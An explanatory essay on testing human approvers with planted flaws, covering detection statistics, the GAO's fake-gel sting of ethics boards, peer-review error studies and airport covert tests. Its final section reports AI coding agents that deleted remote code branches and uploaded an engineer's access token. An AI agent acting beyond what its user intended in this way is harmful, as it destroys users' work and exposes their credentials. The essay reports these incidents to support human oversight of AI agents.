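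The result can also be combined with her ordinary rejection rate to estimate how many bad payments she approves. Suppose she rejects 2% of real payments, and the test shows that she rejects 80% of bad ones and 0.5% of sound ones. By the epidemiologists' formula, the base rate of bad payments is then (2% − 0.5%) / (80% − 0.5%), or about 1.9%. She approves a fifth of those, or about 0.4% of all payments. This estimate holds only if real bad payments are as easy to spot as the planted ones.

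### Designing the test

The tester starts by choosing a class of flaws, because the result will apply only to that class. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewing systems. All the systems missed the same seven errors, each of which Litvak had created by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. A tester who only inserted mistakes would not have found this weakness.

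Detection rates also depend on how severe the planted errors are. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) graded its planted errors from subtle to blatant, and almost every system caught more of the blatant ones on average. Human experts showed the same pattern in *EduPanel* (2026), where they checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that were deliberately wrong. They caught 29% of the ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. A tester could make the same experts look better or worse by changing the size of the errors, so reporting a detection rate for each size is safer than reporting a single average.

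Each flawed proposal then needs a sound twin that is the same in every other respect. If the flawed invoice comes from an invented supplier, its twin is an invoice for a similar amount, with similar paperwork, from a supplier that exists. The treasurer should see only one member of each pair, chosen at random, since seeing both would give the test away. If she refuses many more flawed invoices than sound ones, she must be responding to the flaw. The best system in Litvak's test caught 71 of the 100 errors, but Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so we can't tell how many sound passages it would also have criticized. Somebody also has to check that the twins are sound, because a genuine invoice used as a template may contain an error.

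The planted proposals should arrive unannounced, at random times, through the same channel as real ones. The tester keeps a list of them hidden from the approver and records each decision with the reasons she gives. The tester should decide beforehand what counts as a refusal. If the treasurer writes back to ask for the supplier's registration number, she has neither approved nor refused. The tester can reply as a fraudster would, with a plausible number, and count her final decision. This also shows whether her questions would stop a fraudulent payment or only delay it.

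Finally, nobody must carry out a planted proposal that the approver lets through. The charity could ask its bank to hold any payment to the accounts on the tester's list. The hold has to come after the treasurer's decision and be invisible to her. Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* quotes a similar warning from a standard guide to software engineering, that planting faults in a program "involves the obvious risk of leaving them there". Refusals can do harm too. A treasurer who spots a fake supplier may call the police, so someone she would tell first should know about the test.

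### How many planted flaws are enough

Suppose the treasurer catches all 30 invented suppliers. Her true miss rate could still be well above zero, because a person who misses one in ten would catch 30 in a row about 4% of the time. The usual convention is to find the miss rate *m* at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

where *n* is the number of planted flaws. For 30 flaws this gives 9.5%, and for 300 it gives 1.0%. Statisticians call these upper bounds at 95% confidence. A good shortcut is the "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand: if something never happens in *n* trials, its rate is probably no higher than 3/*n*. Someone who wants 99% confidence can replace the 3 with 4.6, so 30 out of 30 then leaves room for a miss rate of about 15%.

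| Planted flaws, all caught | Miss rate could still be (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

To show that an approver misses less than 5% of flaws, the tester must plant 59 and the approver must catch them all. If the approver misses one, the tester needs 93 in total to support the same claim. If the treasurer catches 24 out of 30, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 92%. If she caught 240 out of 300, the range would narrow to 75–84%.

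The same arithmetic applies to sound proposals. If she approves all 30 of the sound twins, her false rejection rate could still be nearly 10%. At that rate, if one proposal in a hundred were bad, she would reject about ten sound proposals for each bad one she stopped.

These formulas assume the trials are independent, but often they are not. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared ways of getting AI systems to find planted bugs in eight pieces of code, running each method three times on each piece. One method found the bug in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24. If all 24 runs were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. But a method that found a bug once usually found it every time, so there were effectively only eight cases. When Kwon corrected for this, the figure rose to about 6%, and the result was no longer significant by the usual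 standard. A tester who makes 300 fake invoices from ten templates has a similar problem, since a treasurer who recognizes one will probably recognize the other 29 made from the same template.

Pooling several approvers' results also hides how uncertain each person's miss rate is. If 30 treasurers each catch all ten seeded errors, the tester has 300 successes and can put the group's average miss rate below about 1%. But any one treasurer's result is still compatible with missing a quarter of such errors.

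### Estimating the flaws nobody found

In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills of IBM suggested planting errors in a program to estimate how many real ones it contained. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, explains that the method comes from wildlife biology. A biologist tags some fish, releases them, and estimates the size of the population from the share of tagged fish in the next catch.

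Suppose a tester plants 20 errors in a document and gives it to a reviewer, who finds five of them along with three real errors. She found a quarter of the planted errors. If she also found a quarter of the real ones, there were 12, and she missed nine. In general,

real errors ≈ real errors found × planted errors / planted errors found.

This is the epidemiologists' formula again, with the false rejection rate set to zero because someone has confirmed that the three errors she found are real.

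The estimate is rough when the numbers are small. Finding five of 20 planted errors is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 9% to 49%, which would mean between six and 35 real errors. The Air Force report gives the example of a program with 80 real bugs and 20 planted ones, in which a programmer finds 25 bugs in all. If five of those are planted, the estimate is 80 real bugs, which is exactly right. If six are planted, the estimate is 63, and if four are, it is 105.

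The more serious difficulty is the assumption that planted and real errors are equally easy to find. If the real errors in the document are half as easy to find as the planted ones, there are about 24 of them and the reviewer missed 21. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested the assumption on 17 programs that different people had written to do the same job. The experimenters made 408 versions, each with one planted error, and measured how long each ran before it failed. Planted and real errors were about equally hard to find overall, but errors of the same type varied a good deal in difficulty, and occasionally a planted error fixed a real one.

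That is fairly encouraging for software, but it is weak evidence about invoices or research protocols. A textbook chapter, *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), calls the assumptions behind such estimates troubling and advises against trusting the estimates much, but says that one with known weaknesses is better than a guess.

The Air Force report also describes a version that needs no planted errors. Two reviewers work on the same document without talking to each other. If one finds 20 errors, the other finds 25, and five are on both lists, the second reviewer has found a quarter of the first one's errors. That suggests the second reviewer's 25 are about a quarter of all the errors, so there are about 100 in total. The estimate will be too low if some errors are so easy that both reviewers find them, and too high if the reviewers look for different things. This method can test approvers without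 deceiving anyone, but it can't reveal flaws that neither reviewer can see.

### Discrimination and the threshold

A treasurer who refuses every payment catches all 30 invoices with planted errors, but she also refuses the 30 matching invoices without errors, so she isn't telling them apart.

Signal detection theory combines the detection rate with the false rejection rate. It assumes that each proposal seems more or less suspicious to the approver. Bad proposals usually seem more suspicious than sound ones, but some sound proposals seem worse than some bad ones. On a graph, the levels of suspicion form two overlapping bell curves, one for sound proposals and one for bad ones. The approver rejects any proposal that seems more suspicious than a certain threshold.

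The distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called *d′* ("d-prime") and measures discrimination:

*d′* = z(detection rate) − z(false rejection rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The threshold, which psychologists call the criterion, is a separate quantity:

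*c* = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

A positive *c* means that the approver leans toward approving, and a negative *c* that she leans toward refusing.

| Approver | Detection rate | False rejection rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 0 |
| Reluctant to refuse | 59% | 1% | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Quick to refuse | 99% | 41% | 2.6 | −1.0 |
| Refuses one in ten by lottery | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1.3 |
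| Experts in *EduPanel* | 44% | 10% | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The top three approvers are equally good at telling bad proposals from sound ones, though one misses 41% of the bad ones and another misses 1%. An organization that wants the reluctant approver to catch more bad proposals can tell her to refuse whenever she has doubts, if it accepts that she will also reject more sound ones. The same instruction would not help with the lottery approver, because her *d′* is zero.

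The formula doesn't work when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, use a standard fix that replaces 0% with 1/(2*N*) and 100% with 1 − 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of trials of that type. With this fix, the treasurer who refused all 30 flawed invoices and all 30 twins has 98.3% for both rates and a *d′* of zero, which is correct because she treated both types the same. The fix also makes a perfect approver's *d′* depend on the size of the test. An approver who makes no mistakes has a *d′* of 4.3 with 30 trials of each type and 5.9 with 300.

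### Unrepresentative flaws

The most common objection to planted flaws is that real ones may be different. Testers tend to plant flaws that are easy to write and score, such as a wrong total. Real fraudsters adapt to the approver, and the worst mistakes may be ones no tester has thought of. Adding more trials won't help, because a tester who sees 300 out of 300 planted flaws caught can be confident about similar flaws but knows little more than before about any others.

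Testers can partly answer the objection by copying flaws from real cases that were discovered later, such as frauds at other charities. They can also ask someone who doesn't know the treasurer's habits, or someone who knows them very well and wants to beat her, to write the invoices. Copies of past frauds show how she would do against ordinary fraudsters, while the determined opponent's invoices show how badly she could do against a clever one.

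A poor result is also easier to interpret than a good one. If the treasurer misses most invented suppliers even when the forgeries are crude, she will very probably miss better forgeries too. But we can't infer from her catching crude forgeries that she would catch better ones.

### Approvers who recognize a test

An approver may recognize a planted proposal from clues unrelated to its error. For example, a fake supplier may have no website, or the tester may always submit on Fridays. An approver who notices can reject the planted invoices without knowing what is wrong with them.

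The sound twins also help here, if the tester produces them in the same way as the flawed invoices. If the treasurer refuses 27 of the 30 flawed invoices and 25 of the 30 twins, but only 1% of real payments, she has evidently learned to recognize the tester's work. The tester can also ask her afterwards which invoices she took for tests, and then calculate the detection rate for the flawed invoices she didn't suspect.

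Approvers may also behave differently because they know that tests happen, even if they can't tell which proposals are tests. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* compared people who were filmed while searching for a target on a screen with people who weren't filmed. Filming changed their threshold but had no reliable effect on their *d′*. If approvers react the same way, expecting a test will distort their detection rate more than their *d′*.

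### When bad proposals are rare

People miss a larger share of the targets they search for when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. Mitroff and Biggs later found a larger difference in data from millions of searches in a game where players look for illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

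If half of the proposals in a test are bad and the approver catches 93% of them, she may catch only 70% in ordinary work, where bad proposals are rare. Her miss rate there would be 30%, more than four times the 7% measured in the test.

The main cause seems to be a shift in the threshold. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target, while *d′* did not reliably change. They found no sign that professionals, such as radiologists and security officers, were less affected than novices. However, *When experience does not promote expertise* found that people checking identity documents also had a lower *d′* when fakes were rare. Attention may matter too, judging by the title of a 2026 paper by Dewis, Hout and colleagues, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Nearly all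 of this research is about looking at pictures. People who read proposals all day are probably affected similarly, but these experiments don't establish that.

If the rarity of bad proposals doesn't change *d′*, a tester can correct for it. Suppose that in a test with many bad proposals, an approver rejects 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones, so her *d′* is 2.6. In ordinary work, where bad proposals are very rare, she rejects only 1% of all proposals. Her false rejection rate there can't be much above 1%, so she must be using a stricter threshold for rejection than in the test. With the same *d′*, she would detect at most about 59% of bad proposals in ordinary work, like the reluctant approver in the table. If rarity also lowers her *d′*, her detection rate will be lower still.

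Planting flaws only as often as real ones occur would be simpler, but it would take a very long time. At a rate of 1%, the tester needs 30,000 proposals to plant 300 flaws. The Utah judges in the warrant study each received about 280 applications in almost three years, so planting at 1% would have given each judge about three tests.

Planting errors frequently changes the approver's performance as well as measuring it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a T or an O among similar letters. Each letter appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials, and the experimenters sometimes mixed in 50 extra trials that always contained a target. In one experiment, where most of the extra targets were of one type, the students' detection rate for that letter in ordinary trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection did not improve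 for a letter that never appeared in the extra trials. Telling the students about each planted target afterwards made them more accurate, but the extra trials helped even without this feedback, apparently because the students came to expect more targets of that type.

So a charity that keeps planting invented suppliers may make its treasurer better at catching them but no better at catching inflated bills. The improvement is welcome, but her score will overstate how well she did before the test and will do after it ends. One solution is to make planting a permanent part of her work, so that the measured detection rate is her actual rate, at least for real flaws that resemble the planted ones.

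Planting errors as a permanent practice is not always the best use of an approver's time. The title of one breast screening study, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols: Inserting Catch Trials Does Not Improve Sensitivity over Double Screening*, reports that planted cases did no better than having a second person read each scan.

### Deceiving the approver

A seeded-error test requires the tester to deceive the approver into believing that a fake proposal is real. She may resent this, and a treasurer who no longer trusts her employer may do her job worse or leave. She may also stop trusting the people who send her invoices. If she finds a real fraud, she may refuse the payment but assume the fraud was only a test, so nobody investigates.

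Reviewing 300 fake proposals at three minutes each also takes 15 hours of her time. That may be reasonable for paid staff, but it is a lot to ask of volunteers. In some settings the deception may be illegal. For example, anyone who swore to a fake warrant application would ordinarily be committing perjury.

An organization can reduce the deception by announcing that it will plant some flaws, without revealing which proposals contain them or when they will arrive. Approvers can then object beforehand or decline the job. The tester can tell them about each planted flaw after they decide. Airports in many countries do roughly this. Their software projects fake weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags and immediately notifies the screener when she catches one. Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners said the system made their work more engaging, so people don't necessarily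 take such tests as an insult.

How the organization uses the results probably matters more to trust than the deception does. An approver who catches 90% of flaws has a 65% chance of missing at least one of ten flaws. A manager who punishes anyone for a single miss will therefore punish most good approvers, and everyone will learn to reject whatever looks like a test. It is fairer to report results for the whole group and to judge individuals only after many trials.

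The case for deceiving approvers is strongest when they have power over people who can't protect themselves. If the police search someone's house, that person can't check whether the judge would have refused a bad application, and has at least as much at stake as the judge. But even then, deception is justified only if a less deceptive method, such as having two people review the same proposals independently, wouldn't reveal the same weakness.

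### Refusing for the wrong reason

Suppose the treasurer refuses an invoice from an invented supplier because it has no date. She has passed the test in the sense that the payment doesn't go ahead, but she would have approved the same invoice with a date on it, so she isn't sensitive to invented suppliers.

Counting only refusals that cite the planted flaw is too strict if applied literally. An experienced treasurer may sense that something is wrong with an invoice without being able to explain it, and people often make up their reasons afterwards. An approver may also cite a real flaw that the tester overlooked, which is a valid reason to refuse.

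The sound twins give a better answer. If a flawed invoice has no date, neither does its twin, so a treasurer who cares only about dates will refuse both. Suppose she refuses 22 of 40 flawed invoices and names the planted flaw in 20 of those refusals. She also refuses four of the 40 twins, or one in ten, for reasons unrelated to the planted flaw. At that rate, we would expect her to refuse about two of the 20 flawed invoices where she missed the flaw, and she refused exactly two. Her detection rate is 55%, but she recognizes the flaw only half the time. If her vague suspicions had been a real response to invented suppliers, she would have refused more than two of those 20.

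## What planted errors revealed in ethics boards, journals and airports

In 2008 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, made up a surgical gel and asked three ethics boards for permission to test it on women. In the US, an ethics board, known as an institutional review board, must approve a clinical trial before it starts. The board must decide that the researchers have minimized the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits. Most boards belong to universities or hospitals, but these three were independent businesses.

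### The invented gel

*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how the GAO assembled the proposal. The investigators, who had no medical expertise, took material from the Internet, deliberately left parts of the plan vague, and invented a company and a lead researcher with a forged medical license. The plan was to pour a liter of the gel, "Adhesiabloc", into each patient's abdomen after surgery, supposedly to help her heal. The protocol described an ingredient that made up 2.5% of the gel but didn't identify the other 97.5%. It also required the surgeon to leave the room before someone else applied the gel. Bart Stupak, the subcommittee's chairman, observed at the hearing that a patient who later fell ill would go back to a surgeon who knew nothing about the gel (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit*,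 2009).

Two boards objected immediately. The manager of one didn't show the protocol to the board's members, and asked for the results of the animal studies it mentioned. The other board asked where the surgery would take place and who would take the tissue samples. One of its members told the GAO that the board had voted unanimously to reject the protocol, which he called the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

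The third board, Coast IRB of Colorado, approved it by seven votes to none. Its minutes called the gel "probably very safe". Before giving final approval, Coast asked only for the patients' consent form to be rewritten at a fifth-grade reading level. In a count of modifications, like the one the FISA court's defenders cite, this change would have registered as an improvement Coast made to the proposal.

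### What the gel added to 356 approvals

Coast's voting record was already suspicious. At the hearing, Representative Edward Markey read out figures from documents that Coast had given the subcommittee. In five years, its board had voted on 356 proposals and approved all 356. Seven members voted on each proposal, and only one of the 2,492 votes was against approval.

Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, disputed the figures. He said that the company had approved more studies than that, that Markey might be looking at numbers from its internal audits, and that some of those audits had overturned earlier approvals. He promised the subcommittee a complete list.

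Even if Markey's figures were right, all 356 studies may have been acceptable. But the GAO had designed the gel study to be bad, and Coast had the evidence that it was. Suppose a good board rejects 90% of protocols this poor and a bad board rejects 10%. A bad board is then nine times as likely as a good one to approve the gel study, so someone who had thought Coast equally likely to be good or bad should now be 90% sure it was bad.

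The investigation also uncovered how Coast reached its decision, which is more informative than the vote. According to Stupak, the board's chair admitted voting for the study without reading the full protocol. She relied on a doctor who had reviewed it for the board, and nobody asked for the data behind its safety claims. The doctor wondered whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the gel, as the company stated, but he told his colleagues by email that the answer wouldn't affect his recommendation. The Mississippi judge said something similar about his warrant.

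### What one protocol per board cannot show

The GAO sent Coast only one bad protocol, and even a good board might miss one in twenty. Coast's approval is therefore weak evidence that it was a bad board, and the two refusals are equally weak evidence that the other boards were good. The GAO didn't send any board a sound protocol for comparison, so the two that refused might have refused anything from an unknown company. This is unlikely, though, because they asked about real gaps in the plan.

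We also don't know whether those questions would have stopped a determined company. Kutz explains that the investigators lacked the technical knowledge to answer them, so they withdrew the protocol before either board reviewed it further. A company with a medical writer might have produced convincing animal data.

The three boards didn't take quite the same test, either. The GAO gave Coast, and apparently only Coast, a false number indicating that the FDA had already cleared the gel for sale. According to its minutes, Coast took the clearance as a reason not to assess the risk further. Coast could have discovered the lie by checking the FDA's online database, but the other boards might have been more lenient if they had been given the same number.

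The results are also weak evidence about ethics boards in general, because the GAO deliberately picked three that asked for relatively little paperwork. Erica Heath, who ran another independent board, said in Applied Clinical Trials' *IRB Found Coasting Through* (2009) that the investigators had gone after the "low-hanging fruit" of the industry, and that even so, two of the three had not approved the study. Dueber reasonably asked why the GAO hadn't tested 40 or 50 boards. Sending one protocol to each of 50 randomly chosen boards would give a rough estimate of how often boards approve such protocols, though it would reveal little about any particular board.

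### Coast's complaint

Dueber told Congress that Coast was the victim of a crime. The GAO had forged a Virginia medical license, invented a company and lied by email, without any reason to suspect Coast of breaking the law. Coast reported this to law enforcement. Medical Device Daily (2009) reports that the company had spent more than $100,000 defending itself and that Dueber blamed the cost for at least five layoffs. He thought Congress should have invited the industry to a conference instead.

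His complaint is partly fair when it comes to the false credentials. None of the three boards questioned the researcher's résumé or license, and Dueber said that federal rules didn't require them to. If the test had been about forged documents, all three would have failed. But Coast could have caught this forgery. The license was dated 1990, and a member of the subcommittee pointed out that Virginia doctors have to renew theirs every two years. After Coast learned of the investigation, its staff needed only three or four hours to establish that the company and its researcher didn't exist.

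But a board can ask what is in a liter of fluid without doubting the doctor's license. The other boards also believed in the doctor, and still thought the study was dangerous.

Coast also argued that the gel was safe. The day before the hearing, it obtained a report from toxicologists who found no scientific basis for calling the ingredients unsafe at the proposed dose. Stupak replied that nobody could know this, since the GAO had never decided what most of the gel contained. The GAO also hadn't checked the other boards' claims that the gel was dangerous. This dispute doesn't affect the result of the test because, like a warrant without probable cause, a study is bad if the board has no adequate grounds for thinking the risk acceptable, even if the patients would not have been harmed.

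An FDA official, Joanne Less, testified that the trial would also have needed the FDA's permission because the device posed a significant risk. If so, the patients had a second safeguard, but it depended on the company applying to the FDA. A dishonest company could have cited its fake clearance and started the trial without applying.

### Choosing the most lenient board

Under the rules at the time, a real company could have ignored the two refusals and used Coast's approval. The FDA had considered making researchers disclose earlier rejections but dropped the idea in 2006 after concluding that shopping around for a board was not a significant problem. If researchers can shop around, participants are only as safe as the most lenient board makes them.

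The GAO tested the demand for lenient boards by setting up a fictitious one, which advertised "Fast Approval!" and had a three-legged dog named Trooper as its president. Five companies inquired, and a sixth sent in a real protocol for a trial involving invasive surgery. Stupak said a research coordinator had attributed the choice to the board's low price and quick turnaround.

In April 2009 Coast agreed to stop reviewing new studies of FDA-regulated products and to stop admitting new participants to existing ones. It was overseeing about 300 active studies, according to FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009). FDA said it had no specific knowledge that any of them lacked adequate protections, and called its action precautionary. Later that month Coast announced that it would close, according to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*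 (2009).

Regulators normally oversee ethics boards by inspecting them. GAO found that the FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between fiscal years 2010 and 2021, when the country had about 2,300 boards. The inspections assess whether boards follow the rules when reviewing research. An inspector who found Coast's paperwork in order could still have missed the problem that the gel exposed.

### Errors in manuscripts

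Journal editors have run larger tests. When a scientist submits a paper, the editor usually sends it to a few experts, called referees or peer reviewers, who list its faults and recommend whether to publish it. The referees only advise, so the editor may catch an error they missed or publish a paper despite an error they reported.

Baxt and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, wrote a fake report of a trial in which the drug propranolol relieved migraines. They put in ten major errors and 13 minor ones and sent it to all 262 reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Of the 203 who replied, 199 made a recommendation:

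| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 117 (59%) | 39% | 25% |
| Revise | 67 (34%) | 30% | 22% |
| Accept | 15 (8%) | 17% | 12% |

On average, the reviewers found about a third of the major errors. They were better at rejecting the paper than at finding its errors, since 59% recommended rejection and one serious error can be reason enough. Even so, 68% didn't notice that the results failed to support the paper's conclusions. At least a quarter of the reviewers must therefore have recommended rejection without noticing this, and might have approved a paper with only that flaw.

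In the same year, Godlee, Gale and Martyn tested whether reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, worked more carefully if they had to sign their reports or didn't know who had written the paper. They added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who responded mentioned an average of two. Neither signing nor hiding the authors' names significantly changed that average.

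Hiding the names roughly halved the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection, although reviewers found about as many weaknesses either way. Those who didn't see the names seem to have been more willing to forgive the faults they found. Counting only rejections would have wrongly made them look less observant.

Godlee and colleagues also sent the paper to one group as an ordinary request from the journal, without telling its members that they were in a study. This group performed about as well as an otherwise identical group that knew about the study, which suggests that, at least for this kind of work, knowing about a test doesn't make people much more careful. But the groups were fairly small, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

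### Training the referees

Schroter and colleagues tested whether training would help by randomly assigning about 600 of the *BMJ*'s reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught course or no training. They sent each reviewer three papers, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. The first paper came before the training, the second soon after it, and the third about six months later.

Before training, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors. *Effects of Training on Quality of Peer Review* (2004) reports that, on the second paper, the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, and the untrained group found 2.13. In the trained groups, 92% and 84% of reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 76% in the untrained group. So about one untrained reviewer in four was willing to let a paper with nine major errors go forward, at least after revision.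 By the third paper, the benefit of training was no longer apparent.

The trained reviewers found more of the errors, so training probably did more than make them stricter. But neither the *BMJ* nor the *Annals* sent out a version of any paper without the planted errors in these experiments, so we don't know how many sound papers the trained reviewers would have rejected.

A second report on the same trial, *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (2008), describes which errors the reviewers found. They were best at noticing biased randomization, where researchers had not used a fair random process to assign patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers.

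A journal can compensate for weak reviewers by using several. If each reviewer has a 29% chance of finding a given major error, as with the first paper in the training trial, at least one of two reviewers will find it about 49% of the time, and at least one of three about 64%. These figures are too high, because reviewers tend to notice the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones.

All these experiments may underestimate what reviewers notice, because they count only what reviewers write down. A referee who finds that the randomization was biased may see no point in listing eight more problems. This also complicates any comparison with AI reviewers. The best system in Litvak's test caught a far higher share of planted errors than the *BMJ*'s referees, but the errors were different, and software can list every possible fault it detects with almost no effort.

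### When the editor ignores the referee

For *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*, published in *Science* in 2013, the journalist John Bohannon wrote a hopelessly flawed paper about a cancer drug made from lichen and sent versions of it to 304 open-access journals, which make their articles free to read and often charge authors a fee. By the time he published, 157 had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it.

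Referees noticed any of the paper's scientific problems in only 36 of the submissions. Editors accepted 16 of those 36 anyway, so those journals failed even though their referees had done their job.

Bohannon's sample of journals, like the GAO's sample of ethics boards, wasn't representative. Almost half the journals came from a list of publishers suspected of taking authors' money without doing proper reviews, and he didn't send the paper to any traditional subscription journals for comparison. His acceptance rate is therefore a poor guide to the whole field.

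### Covert tests at airports

Airport screeners decide whether a bag or passenger may go through, and inspectors have tested them for decades by trying to smuggle fake weapons past them. The table gives the main published figures for the United States. The first two come from a 2000 GAO report, the next three from a classified document that *USA Today* obtained in 2007, and the last two from ABC News.

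| Year and place | Who ran the tests | Share of items missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1978, nationwide | Federal Aviation Administration | 13% |
| 1987, nationwide | Federal Aviation Administration | 20% |
| 2006, Los Angeles | Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | about 75% |
| 2006, Chicago O'Hare | TSA | about 60% |
| 2006, San Francisco | TSA | about 20% |
| 2015, several airports | Homeland Security's inspector general | 67 of 70 |
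| 2017, several airports | Homeland Security's inspector general | roughly 80% |

The later failure rates may be higher because the tests were harder, so they don't show that screeners got steadily worse. The GAO noted in 2000 that screeners did much worse when testers hid objects as a terrorist might. The 2017 figure is also imprecise, since ABC's source said only that 80% was "in the ballpark".

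A screener can fail a test without being careless. In 2007 GAO investigators hid bomb components in their luggage and on their bodies and carried them through checkpoints at 19 airports. They reported that in most cases the screeners seemed to follow the TSA's procedures correctly. The procedures had gaps that more attentive screeners could not have closed.

The results also depend on whether the test is a surprise. Homeland Security's inspector general found that in 2003 and 2004, staff at San Francisco's airport tracked covert testers on security cameras and warned the screeners at checkpoints. This happened before the 2006 tests, so it doesn't explain San Francisco's good result, but it is a reason to ask who knew about the tests beforehand. In 2016 the GAO reported a similar problem with the TSA's own testing program. Screeners did worse when an outside contractor ran the tests than when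 local TSA staff did, which cast doubt on the earlier, better scores.

### Fake threats on the X-ray screen

Covert tests are too expensive to run many times on each screener. Threat image projection, software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags, makes repeated testing cheap. If a screener misses a fake, a message alerts her within seconds. If she flags a bag whose image contains no fake, she knows she has to search it.

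This system went out of use immediately after the September 11, 2001, attacks, partly for fear that screeners would mistake the images for real threats and cause panic and delays. The TSA, which Congress created that November, brought it back in late 2003 with about 2,400 images, up from about 200. A larger library is harder to memorize, and screeners who have memorized the images can score well without getting better at finding real bombs.

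It is still unclear whether continuous testing has made airport screeners better. Governments generally keep the scores secret, and the GAO found in 2016 that the TSA's own data were incomplete. The laboratory experiments by Becker and colleagues suggest that planted images help people find the kinds of target that appear in them, but not other kinds. Practice may also explain part of any rise in scores. Schwaninger, Hofer and Wetter (2007) reported that screeners did better on the job after computer-based training that adapted to their weaknesses.

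Screeners did terribly in covert tests in 2015, more than a decade after the TSA had restored the system. The results don't prove that the system was useless, since screeners might have done even worse without it, and much of what the inspectors carried was probably never in a bag. In one test, an inspector set off an alarm, and the screener who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back, a mistake that practice with X-ray images would not have prevented.

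### Knowledge, difficulty and consequences

The tests differed in ways that make it impossible to rank ethics boards, referees and screeners by their scores:

| Test | Did the approvers know? | How obvious was the flaw? | What followed a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO's gel | No | Very, to two of the three boards | Coast closed |
| Journal experiments | Some knew that they were in a study | Varied from error to error | Nothing for the referee |
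| Covert airport tests | Supposedly not, but some had warning | Varied, and harder in later tests | Retraining, and in 2015 a new head of the TSA |
| Threat image projection | They knew that fakes would appear, but not when | Varied from image to image | An immediate message, and sometimes more training |

Comparisons within a field are more useful because the task stays the same. Airport screeners scored much lower when the objects were harder to find, whereas telling referees about a study made no clear difference. A tester with a limited budget should therefore probably focus more on choosing realistic flaws than on hiding that a test is taking place. But the tester should still keep the exact timing secret, as the case of San Francisco's security cameras showed.

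The consequences of failure varied widely, and not in proportion to the evidence. Coast went out of business after failing to catch one planted protocol, although the FDA also had Coast's minutes and had already sent it a warning letter about another matter in 2008. The *BMJ*'s referees missed most of the major errors in three papers and faced no penalty. That is reasonable for volunteers who agreed to help with research, but it means nobody knows whether they would have read more carefully if their reputations had been at stake.

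## Tests of people who approve the actions of AI agents

A programmer who works with an AI coding agent may have to approve dozens or hundreds of its actions in a day, whereas an ethics board votes on one protocol at a time. A coding agent is a program that uses an AI model to write code, edit files and run commands on the user's computer. Nearly all of its commands are harmless, but a few could wipe a database or send a password to a stranger, and the user is supposed to refuse those. Researchers have begun to plant dangerous commands and faulty code to see whether users reject them, and have run similar tests on people who check an AI's grades and figures.

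### Permission prompts and plans

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks for approval in two ways. In manual mode, it stops before most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network, and shows the user the proposed action. In plan mode, it studies the project and writes a plan, and normally can't edit anything until the user approves. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the user can then let the agent carry out the plan without routine prompts, approve the plan but review each edit, or choose "No, keep planning" and tell the agent what to change. Under the first option, one approval can cover dozens of later actions.

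A command can be bad without being malicious. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which an agent did more than its user intended. One agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work, from a remote code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster. Deleting those branches would have been fine if the user had asked for it, so whether a command is bad often depends on what the user wants. The user knows that best, which is a good reason to ask for human approval.

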